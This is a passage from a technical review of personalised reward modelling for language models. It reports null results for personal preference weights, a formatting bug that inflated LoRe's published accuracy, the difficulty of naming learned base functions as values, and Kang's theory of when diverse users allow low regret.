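| Simulated users with planted preferences | 52% | 91% |
| PRISM with opposite preferences added | 57% | 88% |
| Community Alignment as collected | 67% | 67% |

In Community Alignment, removing the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Including them gave no reliable gain on PRISM's real ratings either. Weakening or dropping the penalty on personal deviations made no difference, and keeping only the 37 people who had rated at least 250 pairs didn't either.

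Personal weights didn't help new users either. Eldagla and colleagues learned the base functions from 140 people and then fitted weights for another 60. With five ratings per person, the personal weights predicted 65.4% of their choices, compared with 66.6% for the shared function alone. With 50 ratings, the personal weights predicted 66.1%. The shared function was still better than the original reward model, which predicted 63.8% of the same choices.

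These results conflict with those of Bose and colleagues, who reported 71.0% accuracy for LoRe on PRISM and 62.5% for a single pooled reward model, with only about four rated examples per user. A bug in LoRe's released code explains part of the conflict. The code stored each chosen answer as ordinary text but each rejected answer as a list, which put brackets and quotation marks around it. A program could therefore identify the rejected answer from the punctuation alone. The answers held back for testing had the same marks, so the test didn't reveal the problem.

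With the bug, LoRe predicted about 98% of the test choices. After the correction, it predicted about 59%, no better than the reward model it started from. Bose and colleagues told Eldagla and colleagues privately that the bug had affected their published results. It isn't clear how much of the 71.0% was due to the bug, since the released code scored far higher. Bose and colleagues also reported a smaller gain for 40 people who had rated summaries of Reddit posts, with 66.5% against 63.7% for a pooled model. Eldagla and colleagues did not retest that result.

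On the corrected Community Alignment data, LoRe scored about 3 points below the original reward model, while Reward Basis Decomposition scored 3 points above it. LoRe fitted 99.5% of the ratings it had trained on but predicted only 61% of new ones, so it had mostly memorised its training data. Reward Basis Decomposition fitted 72.5% of its training ratings and predicted 67% of new ones. Its advantage comes from penalties that discourage memorising rather than from a better account of how people differ.

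### What the null result can show

Personal weights didn't improve predictions for these two groups of people, with this embedding and this kind of model. This is a warning to companies that want to sell personalised answers based on similar data. Developers should also compare a personalised model with a good shared one. If Eldagla and colleagues had compared theirs only with the original reward model, they might have credited personalisation with the 3-point gain.

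The results don't show that people have the same values or weigh them in the same way. In the PRISM test, the method easily found even the weakest signal that Eldagla and colleagues added, so we don't know how weak a preference has to be before the method misses it. Real preferences may also depend on the topic. A person may want blunt answers about tax and gentle ones about illness, and a fixed set of weights can't describe this unless the base functions change with the topic. The embedding comes from a reward model trained to predict preferences in general, so it may also have lost details that matter only to some people.

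Other results are mixed. Kang, whose theory of personalised rewards is discussed below, cites work by Rezk and colleagues in which models without personalisation often did as well as personalised ones or better. But Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) report in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that their method beat both pooled and personalised models on three benchmarks, including PRISM. They retrained a small language model instead of keeping the embedding fixed, which may have let them pick up personal preferences that a fixed embedding misses, though the studies also differ in other ways.

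Even a clear gain from personal weights wouldn't show that people differ in their weights rather than in their value content, because a model with shared base functions can only represent both kinds of difference as a difference in weights. The two-stage method misread Ben's belief about fuel in a similar way.

### Naming a base function

A base function need not match a recognisable value, although researchers often describe base functions as if each one did. Lee and colleagues write that theirs represent distinct styles, such as conciseness, formality or empathy, but this assumes that their program will produce those styles. The program starts with random bases and adjusts them to predict choices, while keeping them different from one another. It could equally well produce one base that mixes conciseness with formality and another that mixes formality with empathy.

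Where readers need separate axes, Eldagla and colleagues suggest choosing the base functions by taking the directions along which users vary most and then rotating them into a simpler pattern. This rule is a convenient normalisation because everyone who applies it to the same fitted model gets the same axes. However, it gives no reason to think that people's values lie along those axes, and a different group of users could produce different ones.

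Another approach is to compare a learned function with directions for named concepts. To get a direction for "confidence", Eldagla and colleagues had a language model write pairs of answers that differed in how confident they sounded, then averaged the difference between the two answers' embeddings across pairs. They did this for eleven concepts and used the cosine to compare each direction with the shared reward function, which the mixing ambiguity doesn't affect. The cosine is 1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

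Seven of the eleven concepts matched the shared function better than random directions did, but the best match, confidence, had a cosine of only 0.08. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a cosine that small can be statistically significant and still leave almost all of the function unexplained.

The named directions also depended on which language model wrote the examples. When two models wrote examples from identical instructions, their directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.67. The cosine was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, meaning the two repetition directions were somewhat opposed, although both sets of examples looked correct to a reader. Chance variation doesn't explain this, because Eldagla and colleagues got nearly the same direction from whichever half of one model's examples they used. A function may therefore seem to reward repetition when measured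 with one model's examples but penalize it when measured with the other's.

Two reward functions can make almost the same predictions even when their numbers differ greatly. Eldagla and colleagues divided 941 users into two groups and learned a shared reward function from each. The cosine between the two functions was only 0.37, but their scores for new pairs had a correlation of 0.92, and both predicted the second group's choices about equally well. Many of the 4,096 numbers that describe an answer probably rise and fall together from one answer to the next, so a function can use one in place of another with little effect on its predictions. Someone who tried to infer what people value from a function's numbers might therefore reach different conclusions depending on which of the two they examined.

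To justify calling a base function "honesty", we need evidence about honesty in particular, such as the labelled comparisons in the firefighter example. We could also write some pairs of answers that differ only in honesty and others that differ only in warmth or length, then check that the function's output differs within the honesty pairs but not within the others. This test is only as reliable as our ability to write answers that differ in a single respect.

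### When users are diverse enough

Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks the less demanding question of when ratings from many users let a program give each of them the best answer. In Kang's model, a program repeatedly gets a random prompt from a random user, shows them some answers and records which one they pick. It then refits the shared functions and all the weights to every choice so far. Its *regret* is how much higher the user's own reward function scores the best answer than the one the program ranks highest. If the program learns well, its total regret eventually stops growing.

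Kang's condition concerns how much the users differ. Suppose a rival model has nearly the right weights but the wrong base functions, and let g be the list of its errors for some answer, with one number for each base function. A user with weights w sees the answer's total change by w·g. The average squared change over all users is

gᵀGg, where G is the average of wwᵀ over users.

The population is *diverse* if this quantity, averaged over answers, can't get close to zero for any rival model that would cause noticeable regret. Users' weights therefore have to span the directions in which an error could change the best answer. Kang shows that weights spanning every direction are enough, because any error then changes some user's total.

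Two users with identical weights don't span every direction. Victor and Wanda both give honesty and warmth weights of 0.5, so all four entries of G are 0.25. If a model scores an answer 1 point too high for honesty and 1 point too low for warmth, then g = (1, −1) and gᵀGg = 0. Neither user's total changes, so no number of ratings from them would reveal the mistake. The program could even learn the average of honesty and warmth as both of its base functions.

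| | Honesty | Warmth | Total for Victor and Wanda | Total for Uma | Uma's total in the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank answer | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| Tactful answer | 2 | 4 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |

Victor and Wanda still get the tactful answer, which suits them both. When Uma joins, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, she also gets the tactful answer, although she would much prefer the frank one. If the program keeps its base functions and its weights must sum to one, even thousands of ratings from Uma won't help, because the two base functions are identical and any weighted average of them is the same function. If Wanda's weights had been 0.8 and 0.2, the program would have needed two different base functions to fit both her and Victor. With unrestricted weights, it could then have represented Uma as well.

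The proof that diversity is enough has three main steps:

1. Kang assumes that every user's best answer beats the runner-up by some minimum margin. Small errors in the scores then don't change any recommendation, and regret is either zero or above a fixed minimum.
2. If users are diverse, any model that gives worse recommendations also predicts their choices worse, by at least a fixed amount.
3. The program keeps trying a range of answers, so this difference shows up in the data. The chance that a bad model still fits best shrinks exponentially as ratings accumulate, and the expected regret from all future rounds adds up to a finite number.

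Kang also claims that diversity is necessary, and proves that without it, total regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds. This half of the result is less convincing, because the paper's general assumptions already guarantee diversity, so the lower bound never applies when they hold. An appendix proves that, under those assumptions, any model with worse recommendations must predict choices measurably worse, and another theorem shows that this property is equivalent to diversity.

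Victor's and Wanda's choices can't separate honesty from warmth, but errors in separating the two don't change which answer is best for either of them, so they count as diverse in Kang's sense. Differences in weights matter more for newcomers like Uma, but Kang's main theorems cover only a fixed, finite set of users.

The simulations don't test the claim of necessity either. One simulated ten users with ten base functions, and each user had 100 prompts and 100 possible answers. Kang ran the program three times for 400,000 rounds, varying how strongly it favoured answers it already rated highly. In the most exploratory run, it made its last mistake in round 102,781. In the other two, total regret rose by less than 1% in the second half. In a second set of simulations with 10, 50 or 100 users, average regret fell roughly exponentially as the number of ratings increased.

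In the long runs, the users' weights spanned all ten dimensions, and users would have picked their best answer over the runner-up at least 73% of the time. Kang reports no run in which the users were too similar, so the simulations don't show what happens in that case. Real answers are also often closer in quality than the simulated ones, which would make the best one harder to find.

### Good answers without the right values

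Diverse weights don't remove the mixing ambiguity. Kang's proof identifies each user's total for each answer, apart from a constant, but not the base functions behind the totals. A program needs only the totals to choose the best answer. Selma's and Tomas's weights span both dimensions in every row of their table, so they are equally diverse whether the program's base functions are honesty and warmth or two mixtures of them. A program could therefore always recommend the right answer to both users even if neither would recognise its base functions as values.

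Skalse and Abate would call this ambiguity harmless if the program only has to choose answers. It causes trouble when people use the base functions or weights for something else. For example, a company might report that its users give honesty 60% of the weight, or average the weights of people who share an account.

It might also let users adjust the weights. Bose and colleagues point out that developers can train a separate language model for each base function and combine them in any proportion when someone asks a question. Suppose a developer offers a slider for each base function and labels one "honesty", but it actually controls 1.3 × honesty − 0.3 × warmth. A patient who moves it up to get franker medical advice will also get colder advice. The developer could not have discovered the wrong label from users' overall ratings, but could have discovered it by having graders compare answers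 on honesty alone.
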